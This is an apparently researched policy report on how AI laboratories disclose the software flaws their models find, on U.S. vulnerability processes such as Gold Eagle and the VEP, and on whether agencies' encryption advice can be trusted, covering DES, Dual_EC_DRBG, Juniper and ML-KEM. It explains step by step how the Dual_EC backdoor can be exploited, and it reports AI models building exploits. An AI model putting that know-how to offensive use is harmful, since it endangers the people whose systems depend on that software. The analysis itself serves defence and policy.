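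These numbers are not directly comparable with Healey's. An agency mostly collects flaws it can use against its targets, while many of Anthropic's are minor or sit in software few people run. Jay Gazlay, who manages software flaws at CISA, said in October that most flaws can safely be ignored, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. But some are extremely serious. Mythos found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank.

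Other companies also hold large collections of flaws. Glasswing's members found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. The software company Chainguard said in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that it had collected over 40,000 findings before it began disclosing them in late September, starting with a cautious batch of 50.

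A foreign intelligence service would want a list of the software flaws that AI models have found. A laboratory that searches for flaws therefore has one more secret to protect, and it can reduce the risk by quickly reporting what it finds.

### How a laboratory reports a flaw

Anthropic's process works roughly as follows:

1. A Claude model finds a possible flaw, and Anthropic adds it to a list for human review.
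2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic skips this step for some flaws, for example when a maintainer asks for unreviewed findings.
3. The maintainer receives the report privately.
4. The maintainer has a limited period to fix the flaw before Anthropic publishes anything about it. The usual period in the industry is 90 days or until a patch is available.
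5. When the period ends, Anthropic publishes the name of the project and the details.

Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, often before it has told the maintainer. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but changing a single word would change the code. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered them.

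An intelligence agency could do the same with the flaws it keeps. When the agency disclosed a flaw, outsiders could find out how long it had held it, which the published American statistics do not show. This would still require some trust. The dates in Anthropic's ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. The ledger also covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it would omit any flaw the company had decided to keep for itself.

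Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, popularized the 90-day deadline. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Google usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. Since July 2025, the team has also named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw itself. OpenAI's policy, published in June 2025, sets no fixed deadline. This gives overworked maintainers more time, but with a fixed deadline outsiders would be more likely to notice if an agency persuaded a laboratory to delay disclosure.

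### What agencies learn before the makers do

Anthropic's published process does not include telling an intelligence agency about a flaw. Google also seems to report flaws to the software's maker. Google (2026) told a House committee in June 2026 that it had caught criminals using an AI model to help find a zero-day, which they planned to use against many victims at once. Google worked directly with the maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could carry out the attack. There is no public evidence that an agency has asked a laboratory to hold back a report.

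Agencies may get early access to the model itself. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model, if the developer agrees, before the model goes to other trusted partners. An agency with such a model can search any software it chooses, so it does not need the laboratory's list of flaws.

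Thirty days could be long enough to find many flaws. Chainguard ran Mythos on one open-source project for six hours and confirmed more than a dozen, most of which would let an attacker in without a password. Software makers in Project Glasswing have had Mythos Preview since April, so they could search their own products, while the maintainers of a small project outside the programme would have to wait for someone to tell them about its flaws.

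*Policy Pulse* complained that the order makes it normal for laboratories to notify the government before defenders, and that it provides no route for reporting the flaws themselves. The first complaint is fair about access to models, but the order does not ask laboratories to report a flaw to the government before telling the software's maker.

### Gold Eagle

The same order required the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm which flaws are real, and get the most important patches out first. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving reports of flaws.

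The administration did not at first say which agency would run the Gold Eagle initiative from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, the law firm Wiley listed the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as the initiative's managers in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

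CISA handles the reports. Gold Eagle's software checks each one and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). If a report qualifies, CISA opens a case on VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. CISA aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Nobody has to take part, and the clearinghouse cannot order a company to fix anything.

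It is unclear whether the NSA sees unpatched flaws reported to Gold Eagle. The order requires the Treasury to consult the Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, when forming the clearinghouse. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) describes a larger role, listing the director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse. Neither role necessarily gives NSA analysts access to the reports, but no public rule prohibits it.

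The order does not forbid agencies to use the flaws for attack either. Older laws come closest to a ban. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a statute that lets the agency receive information about flaws "for a cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting systems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also limits agencies' use of information that companies share under it, mainly to defence and the investigation of certain serious crimes. But the core protections in that law were authorised only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A laboratory should check whether Congress has renewed them before it sends anything. It could also ask CISA to promise in writing, as the NCSC has, to keep outsiders' reports out of the equities process.

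Gold Eagle is operating, but it is hard to say how well because there is no public count of the flaws it has helped to fix. On 28 October Gazlay said that the programme was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

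The clearinghouse's main benefit to a laboratory would be help reaching hospitals, banks and power companies that the laboratory has no contact with. The main drawback is that another organisation would hold a list of unpatched flaws. *Gold Eagle won't stop breaches on its own* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary, asks how the clearinghouse will protect that list. When a laboratory already knows the software's maker, it has little reason to involve the clearinghouse before the maker has a fix.

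### Does the VEP cover flaws found with a laboratory's model?

The NSA reportedly has access to Mythos models. If one of its analysts used such a model to find a flaw in a common router, the NSA would normally have to submit the flaw for review under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

The exception for non-disclosure agreements could prevent some disclosures. It covers agreements with private companies that restrict what the government may disclose, and under the executive order, access to covered models should come with "nondisclosure requirements". A laboratory would want these to protect its model. But if the agreement covered everything the government learned by using the model, an agency could argue that it was not free to tell the maker of the router. The laboratory could prevent this by stating in the contract that the agreement does not restrict the disclosure of flaws in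 other companies' products.

The government's own practice falls short of the advice it gives software makers. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and their Japanese and Dutch partners published a guide that encourages software makers to accept reports from outside researchers. It also tells them to drop non-disclosure terms that would stop a researcher from ever publishing, according to *Policy Pulse*.

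AI models have also exposed a gap in what the VEP counts as a new flaw. Gazlay said that a CISA team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash software, into one that lets an attacker run programs on the machine. If the maker already knew about the minor flaw, the agency could argue there was nothing to submit, even though it had learned that the flaw was far more dangerous than the maker believed. A similar case involved a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. There had been signs of the flaw since 2024, but nobody grasped how serious it was until researchers used AI in August 2026.

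A government red team might also find a zero-day while testing the laboratory's own network, perhaps in a server's firmware. The VEP should apply then too. If the team includes the flaw in its report, the laboratory can tell the maker, as long as the agency has not classified the report or made the laboratory promise to keep it secret. The laboratory should settle these terms before the test begins. It should also require the team to report every badly configured system, because the VEP does not cover those.

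Private companies may soon hold more of these flaws on the government's behalf. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 allows vetted firms to carry out offensive operations and does not mention disclosing flaws, according to *Policy Pulse*. A laboratory that sells access to its best models could decide for itself whether such firms may use them to look for zero-days, and what the firms must do with any they find.

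### Healey and Daniel's proposal to move beyond the VEP

In September 2026, Daniel and Healey argued that AI is finding so many software flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep secret for offensive operations, and should move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Daniel's opinion is notable because he published the questions that officials ask when they decide. The two also recalled that some flaws were so dangerous that NSA hackers wanted to tell the software's makers, so a better process would not necessarily set defenders against spies.

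The number of flaws is a good reason to take the proposal seriously. The VEP disclosed 39 flaws in a year, and its short deadlines may be manageable at that rate. But Anthropic's models produced more than 100 candidate flaws a day over the past year. If agencies found even a tenth as many, officials from ten departments could not consider each one carefully.

One solution would be to disclose every flaw automatically unless an agency asks to keep it secret. The agency would have to argue for each exception, and the board could spend its time on the few flaws worth arguing about. However, a busy board might approve the exceptions automatically too. Limiting how many flaws each agency may keep secret would help, because an agency at its limit would have to disclose one before keeping another.

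The security company Rapid7 has also called for an updated Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Kenway and Garcia (2021) complained in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, before Mythos existed, that the process lacked accountability and public trust. A paper excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for governments, makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure internationally. But these critics do not all want the same reforms, and an administration could use the flood of flaws found by AI as an excuse to review fewer of them.

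Anthropic's published figures cover open-source software, while agencies may get more use out of flaws in commercial products whose code is secret. The large number of flaws found by AI models may therefore have little effect on the current process for now. That will probably change soon, because the makers of many such products belong to Project Glasswing and can search their own code.

### Cheap discovery and slow repairs

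AI both strengthens and weakens the case for disclosing software flaws. If flaws are easy to find, others are more likely to discover one that an agency keeps secret. But if organisations are slow to install patches, disclosure protects fewer of them, and attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

There is already some evidence of more rediscovery. In April 2026 a security analyst, Himanshu Anand, reported a flaw that let people buy from an online shop without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes this case and another, in which a researcher agreed with the distributors of Linux to keep a flaw quiet for five days, but other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. These anecdotes do not give an annual rate, but they make it risky to rely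 on RAND's 5.7% a year for flaws that a model can find.

The evidence of slow patching is stronger. The telephone company Verizon puts the median time to patch at 43 days and rising. Attackers can be much faster. Anand compared the old and new versions of React, a popular tool for building websites, and with a language model's help had a working exploit within 30 minutes.

The PHP flaw illustrates both problems. PHP's developers worked quietly on a fix from August until late October, but attacks began before they could announce it, according to Che in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*. A week after the announcement, the United States had patched just over a quarter of its exposed services, and China had patched 4%.

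It might seem to follow that agencies should keep more flaws secret until people learn to patch faster. But slow patching also makes secrecy more dangerous, because if an attacker finds the hidden flaw, everybody still has to install a patch, and they start after the attacks have begun. A simple calculation shows how these effects compare. Let:

- *p* be the chance that an attacker independently finds a flaw that an agency keeps secret
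- *q* be the chance that attackers use the flaw if the agency discloses it
- *D* be the damage they can do while people are slowly patching
- *S* be the extra damage they can do with a secret flaw before defenders notice

Disclosure then causes expected damage of *qD*, and secrecy causes *p*(*S* + *D*). Disclosure is safer when:

*p* > *qD* / (*S* + *D*)

For an ordinary flaw, *q* is tiny. Google's threat researchers found that attackers had exploited about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if *S* and *D* are equal, disclosure is safer whenever *p* is above 0.1%, far below any estimate of rediscovery.

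The flaws that agencies most want to keep are different, because attackers will almost certainly use them. If *q* is 1 and *S* equals *D*, disclosure is safer only when *p* is above 50%. Over five years, RAND's rate gives a *p* of 25% and the Harvard rate gives 62%, so disclosure is safer at the Harvard rate but not at RAND's. If attackers could do four times as much damage before anybody noticed as they could during patching, the threshold would fall to 20%, and disclosure would be safer at either rate.

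The calculation leaves out the value of the intelligence an agency gains from a secret flaw, so it shows only which choice is safer for defenders. It also treats *D* as the same in both cases. Even with these limits, it suggests that easier discovery through AI should favour disclosure on the whole. AI also makes it easier to turn patches into exploits, which raises *q*, but for the most valuable flaws *q* was already close to 1, so *p* has far more room to rise.

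Slow patching also means agencies lose less by disclosing a flaw than they used to. If 96% of China's exposed services are still vulnerable a week after a patch comes out, American spies can get into many of them. But the best-protected targets, which are often the ones spies care about most, will patch sooner.

A well-run laboratory has more to gain from disclosure than most organisations. It can install a patch within a day or two and keep unpatched servers off the internet until then, so its own *D* is small. A hospital with old computers and no security staff may be less safe for some weeks after a disclosure. An agency that weighs the interests of the whole country could therefore defensibly keep a flaw secret, even when doing so is bad for the laboratory it is advising.

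## Whether agencies' advice on encryption can be trusted

Bad advice on encryption can do more damage than an agency's silence about an existing software flaw, because a laboratory that follows the advice builds a new weakness into its own defences. There is strong evidence that the NSA once promoted an encryption standard with a backdoor. It also helped to strengthen an earlier standard, and for years outsiders could not tell whether its involvement was making encryption stronger or weaker.

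### What depends on encryption

Laboratories use encryption in at least four ways:

- Servers encrypt the data they exchange with each other and with customers, usually with a protocol called TLS.
- The laboratory encrypts its stored model weights, so that a stolen disk is useless without the key.
- Devices called hardware security modules hold the most important keys and use them without revealing them.
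- Some chips offer attestation, which means that they sign a statement of exactly what software they are running. The laboratory can then refuse to send weights to a machine that somebody has altered.

All of these need random numbers, because a secret key is usually a long random number or something calculated from one. An attacker who can predict a laboratory's random numbers can work out its keys without breaking any encryption.

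A laboratory can't avoid the NSA's influence just by refusing to talk to it. Makers of hardware security modules usually want government certification, which requires NIST-approved algorithms, and the law requires NIST to consult the NSA.

### DES

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a standard way to encrypt unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The bureau published the result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977.

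Critics distrusted the "S-boxes", tables that DES uses to scramble small groups of bits, because neither IBM nor the NSA would explain them. In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a small difference between two messages affects their encrypted versions. They found that the DES tables resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. He said they had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the attack would have worked against many other ciphers. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables.

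According to the same history, the NSA wanted a shorter key. IBM had planned 64 bits, the agency asked for 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long as trying every 56-bit key. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

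In a mailing-list message headed *draft-connolly-tls-mlkem-key-agreement*, Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer and persistent critic of the NSA, says an internal NSA history shows the agency deciding to keep public standards "weak enough" for it to break. The declassified history presents this as a question of whether a standard could stop everything except a very expensive attack. But DES fits that description well, since it protected people from everyone who could not afford to try all the keys.

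Outsiders could see immediately that the NSA's advice on the Data Encryption Standard had made the key too short, but they needed more than a decade to learn that the standard's unexplained tables were sound. So a laboratory should not assume that an unexplained design choice hides a backdoor, though it has no good reason to accept such a choice either.

### How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor works

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators that NIST approved in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point *P* by a whole number *r* means adding *r* copies of *P*. A computer can calculate *rP* quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find *r* from *P* and *rP* on a curve this large.

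The standard contains two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator also keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. In each round it does the following:

1. It calculates *sP* and takes the x-coordinate as a new number, *r*.
2. It calculates *rQ*, drops the first 16 bits of the x-coordinate and outputs the other 240.
3. It calculates *rP* and takes the x-coordinate as the next state.

On this curve there is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Someone given only *P* and *Q* cannot find *d*. But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *e* first, set *Q* = *eP*, and then easily calculated *d*, the inverse of *e* modulo the number of points on the curve.

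Somebody who knows *d* and sees the generator's output can predict what comes next:

1. They take one 240-bit output and try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Only about half of these are x-coordinates of real points, so roughly 32,768 candidates for *rQ* remain.
2. They multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*.
3. They take the x-coordinate of *rP*, which is the generator's next state.
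4. They run the generator forward from each candidate state and keep the one that matches the next bits of real output.

Two points, *A* and −*A*, share each x-coordinate, but the attacker can use either, because *dA* and −*dA* also share an x-coordinate. The attacker can now calculate every later output until the generator takes in fresh randomness. If a server reveals one output publicly and uses the next to make a key, the attacker can calculate the key.

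This is an almost perfect "nobody but us" backdoor. A foreign agency that knows exactly how it works still can't use it without *d*.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. They chose their own *Q*, so that they knew *d*, and found that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. The designers could have answered them by showing that *Q* came from an innocent source, but never did. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to get government certification. The generator was also much slower than the alternatives, and researchers had already found a slight bias in its output, so engineers had little reason to want it.

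### What is proved and what is inferred

The suspicion became much stronger in September 2013, when the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden. The documents described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that included influencing commercial products and encryption standards. According to the Times, internal memos indicated that the agency had written the 2006 standard and become its "sole editor". Within days, NIST told people to stop using the generator.

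Emails that NIST later released show that John Kelsey of NIST asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A contractor working on the standard replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a different way of generating *Q* and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. Anyone who had that private key would know *d*.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in RSA's BSAFE software. RSA denied ever agreeing to put a known flaw in its products. It had adopted the generator in 2004, before Shumow and Ferguson's warning, but kept it as the default for six years afterward.

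It was still unclear whether the backdoor would work against real internet traffic, where an attacker sees only a few random bytes from each connection. In 2014 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues tested this on four TLS libraries. They didn't know the real *d*, so they replaced *Q* with points they had chosen themselves, and they decrypted traffic. The C version of RSA's library was the easiest target because it revealed long runs of random output. OpenSSL's certified version was immune only because a bug stopped its Dual_EC_DRBG code from working.

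| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anyone who knows *d* can predict later output | Mathematical proof, and experiments with substitute points |
| The NSA shaped the standard and opposed a safer way of choosing *Q* | Leaked memos described by the press, and NIST's released emails |
| The NSA paid RSA to make the generator the default | Reuters's sources; RSA disputed what the deal meant |
| The NSA knows *d* | Inference from the facts above; nobody has published *d* |
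| The NSA used *d* to read traffic | No direct public evidence |

The NSA very probably knows *d*. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for pushing a slow generator, refusing to explain its constants and blocking the fix that would have removed the suspicion. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007, but he did not say whether the agency knew *d*.

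### Somebody else changed the lock

Juniper Networks sells firewalls and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. In 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to its ScreenOS software, with its own *Q* instead of the published one. Juniper never publicly explained how it chose this point. The software was supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but it skipped that step because of a programming error.

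In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. Researchers who compared versions of the software discovered that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point in 2012. An intruder who had chosen the new point as *Q′* = *e′P* would know the matching *d′* and could read VPN traffic encrypted by the altered software. Anybody who had known the old *d* would have lost access. The intruder needed to change only this one constant and did not have to add new functions to the program.

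Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had made some of Juniper's contracts conditional on the company using the generator, and that investigators blamed a Chinese hacking group for the 2012 change. Juniper has not publicly confirmed either point. Its customers included US government departments, so if Bloomberg was right, a standard that the NSA had promoted helped Chinese hackers attack the US government.

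No one broke the mathematics of the original backdoor. Its designers apparently trusted that only the owner of *d* could use it, but did not allow for an intruder who could edit the software. A laboratory that installed an agency's backdoored product would face the same danger even if the agency posed no threat to it.

### NIST's legal tie to the NSA

NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its standard in 2015, nearly eight years after the public warning. The law that makes NIST responsible for civilian security standards also requires it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, though it doesn't have to accept the NSA's advice. The consultation is meant to avoid duplicated work and keep civilian standards compatible with those for national security systems.

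In 2014 a committee of outside experts concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and had too few cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice. It wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's suggestions. This is better than ending the consultation, since the NSA probably knows about attacks that academics have not discovered, as it did with DES. If the government had moved the NSA's defenders to a separate agency, NIST could have consulted them with less worry about their motives.

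### Crypto AG, and two ciphers that ISO turned down

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies sold customers machines with weakened encryption and read their messages. The German service left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

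The scheme lasted so long because the designs were secret. Customers could see that a machine scrambled text, but they could not have outside experts examine the algorithm without the company's cooperation. They also bought from a neutral country to avoid depending on a great power, and assumed that the seller was independent of one. A laboratory that bought closed encryption equipment from a private firm to avoid relying on the NSA would be making the same assumption.

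Distrust of the NSA has also hurt designs that may be good. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small, cheap devices, and later asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Delegates from several countries, including allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Some complained that the designers had not explained their choices well enough, and others said they didn't trust the NSA after Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but ISO still left both ciphers out of its standard for lightweight encryption in 2018. Later that year, ISO included them in a separate standard for radio tags.

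Nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions of Simon or Speck. The delegates had no proof of a backdoor, but distrusting the ciphers did little harm because other lightweight designs already existed. Distrust is more harmful when the alternative to an agency's recommendation is to keep using encryption that will eventually fail, as it is for laboratories facing quantum computers.

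### ML-KEM alone, or with an older algorithm?

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that most computers have used to agree on encryption keys. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when they have such a machine. A laboratory's model weights may be obsolete by then, but some of its customers' medical and legal questions will still be sensitive.

NIST ran a public competition for replacements. Cloudflare's *NIST's first post-quantum standards* (2024) counts 82 submissions in 2017, from teams around the world. NIST published the winner for key agreement as a standard, ML-KEM, in August 2024. With ML-KEM, one computer sends a public key to a second computer, which uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the first can decrypt.

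The public key contains a grid of numbers *A* and a list *t* = *As* + *e*, where *s* and *e* are secret lists of small numbers. If *e* were zero, anyone could find *s* with ordinary algebra, but the small errors in *e* make finding *s* extremely hard. Mathematicians study this as a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions.

A laboratory can use ML-KEM alone or in a hybrid, which combines it with an older method. The usual hybrid adds X25519, an elliptic-curve method that Bernstein designed. The computers run both methods and calculate the session key from the combined secrets. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, explains that a properly built hybrid stays secure as long as either part does. If mathematicians break ML-KEM before anybody builds a large quantum computer, X25519 still protects the traffic.

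The agencies disagree about whether this is worth the trouble:

| Agency | Also spies? | Advice on key agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes | ML-KEM alone is enough for national security systems |
| GCHQ, through the NCSC | Yes | Hybrids are acceptable for a time, but ML-KEM alone should be the eventual aim |
| ANSSI (France) | No | Use hybrids during the transition |
| BSI (Germany) | No | Combine ML-KEM with an older method |

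The NSA and GCHQ, the two spy agencies among the four, are less keen on the extra protection of hybrid encryption. That is suspicious, but four agencies are a small sample, and both spy agencies give ordinary engineering reasons. A hybrid has more code, so it has more places for mistakes, and organisations will have to migrate again when the older part becomes useless.

Size is a poor argument against hybrids, which combine ML-KEM with X25519. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) lists 1,184 bytes for the public key in the middle version of ML-KEM and 1,088 for the reply. X25519 adds 32 bytes to each, so leaving it out saves less than 3%.

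### The dispute at the IETF

The argument has been fiercest at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write the specifications for TLS. Connolly's document describes how to use ML-KEM alone, and Bernstein has opposed it since the group adopted it.

His case is partly about the NSA. In a post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), he stresses that the agency's primary mission is signals intelligence. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), he argues that the document creates security risks and breaks the IETF's own policy of resisting mass surveillance. His other worries are technical. ML-KEM's designers offer a proof that relates its security to the lattice problem, but he points out in a later post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that the proof is "non-tight", which means it doesn't rule out ML-KEM being easier to break than that problem.

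Bernstein's accusation about ML-KEM is much weaker than the one about Dual_EC_DRBG. *NSA up to their old tricks* (Williams, 2025) points out that he claims only that ML-KEM might be weak, not that it is weak or has a backdoor. Williams finds a blog post by the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg convincing on the question of a backdoor, but notes that she assumes the NSA would not use weak encryption itself.

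There is some reason to accept that assumption for ML-KEM. The NSA could safely let its own government use Dual_EC_DRBG, because an enemy without *d* could not exploit it. ML-KEM has no fixed point like *Q*. The computer calculates a new grid *A* for each key from a fresh random seed, so there is no obvious place to hide a master key. Any country whose mathematicians found a weakness in the lattice problem could exploit it. The NSA would therefore take a large risk by protecting American secrets with an algorithm it knew to be weak, although it might believe it was years ahead of everybody else.

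Other opponents argue that nobody needs to give up the second layer. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi objected to losing the protection a hybrid gives when one part fails. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, warned that readers would treat publication as an endorsement.

Supporters reply that publishing a specification does not mean recommending it. Dukhovni (2026) says in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the aim is a stable specification for people who choose to use ML-KEM alone. Software makers had already implemented it, and standards bodies for mobile phones and Wi-Fi wanted a document to refer to. Eric Rescorla (2026), who edited the TLS 1.3 specification, said he was "mostly indifferent" to whether the IETF published the ML-KEM-only specification.

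The IETF decides by "rough consensus", which each group's chairs judge without a formal vote. After a first call for objections, the message *WG Last Call* reported no consensus to publish the document as it stood. The campaigner Andrew Lee (2026) claimed that the second call went 22 to 21 against publication, and that an NSA employee who had never posted to the list before wrote in support of it. After the third call, in July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus, putting support at about seven in ten among established participants and people with proven expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, and they declined to release any more analysis.

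Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but the chairs should have explained their counting, and this seems right. One NSA employee's message doesn't show that the agency controlled the outcome. But outsiders can't easily rule out undue influence if the chairs give a fraction and won't say how they arrived at it.

By early November 2026 the document was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication. It will be informational, and its entries in the official registry are marked "N", meaning the IETF takes no position on whether they are suitable. The specifications for hybrids came out in July and August, and the common hybrid with X25519 is marked "Y", for recommended.

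Connolly's document also describes a risk that recalls Dual_EC_DRBG. When a computer wraps a secret with ML-KEM, the recipient recovers the random bytes used. If those bytes come directly from a weak generator, the recipient may be able to predict the generator's later output. ML-KEM reveals 32 bytes this way, the same amount that Shumow and Ferguson needed to predict the output of Dual_EC_DRBG. An earlier version of the algorithm hashed these bytes first, which would have hidden the raw output, but NIST removed that step because its standard already requires an approved generator. A laboratory should therefore check its random number generator before it examines the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM.

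### Anthropic's lattice papers and the NSA's warning

Anthropic published new evidence on 30 November 2026, in four papers on lattices that drew on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of problem behind ML-KEM. The attack is faster than older ones on extremely large keys, but far slower at the sizes people use. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, which helped to develop ML-KEM, said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. GCHQ's cyber centre did not change its migration timetable.

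The papers give hybrids modest support. ML-KEM uses lattices with extra structure, which makes its keys smaller, and Anthropic said its long-term confidence in such lattices had fallen. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers that examined the results. The panel encouraged hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, according to its statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The panel also advised against delaying the move to ML-KEM, since a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort.

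Two days later the NSA warned that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting encryption already in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The browser maker Mozilla said nobody had shared the findings with it.

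Outside experts guessed that the problem involved P-256, an elliptic curve that the NSA stopped recommending in 2015, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. The next day, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its browser would stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. Reporters found that OpenAI's and xAI's websites and Anthropic's API relied on such keys, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believed anybody could break P-256 in practice.

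Only a small group knew the details behind the NSA's warning, so a laboratory outside that group could not verify it. The laboratory could still follow the advice safely, because it needed to replace its older encryption anyway and the replacement came from a public competition. The warning also adds a second reason to use hybrids, which combine X25519 with ML-KEM. If somebody finds a way to break X25519 with an ordinary computer, ML-KEM will still protect the connection.

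### What a laboratory can check

Open competitions are the best protection against a dishonest adviser, because competitors have a strong incentive to attack each other's designs and anyone else can attack them too. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, this way in 2000. Two Belgians created the winning design, and the NSA later approved it for top-secret data. Most laboratories would use AES to encrypt stored weights, and no known quantum attack would make its longest keys unsafe.

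Competitions do not catch every weakness quickly. SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key agreement, survived years of public study before two researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In 2026 NIST dropped HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, after Claude Mythos found an attack on it, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* Laboratories can now contribute to this testing, so they can check agencies' recommendations in a way they couldn't when NIST chose ML-KEM.

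A laboratory can also ask where an algorithm's constants came from. Designers often use the digits of π, or hash a simple published phrase, to show that they didn't work backwards from a secret. If *Q* had come from such a hash, nobody would have known *d*. The phrase has to be obvious, because a designer who knows that one constant in a million is weak can try about a million phrases to find one that produces a weak constant. P-256 fails this test because NSA staff generated the curve from a long number whose origin they never explained, although there is no evidence that the number hides a weakness.

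Combining algorithms helps with random numbers as well as with key agreement. A server can take one stream of bits, *X*, from a government-approved generator and another, *Y*, from an unrelated source, then output 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If *Y* is truly random and independent of *X*, the result is unpredictable even to someone who knows all of *X*. Juniper's firewalls had a second generator that never ran, so the laboratory has to confirm that its software actually uses the combined output.

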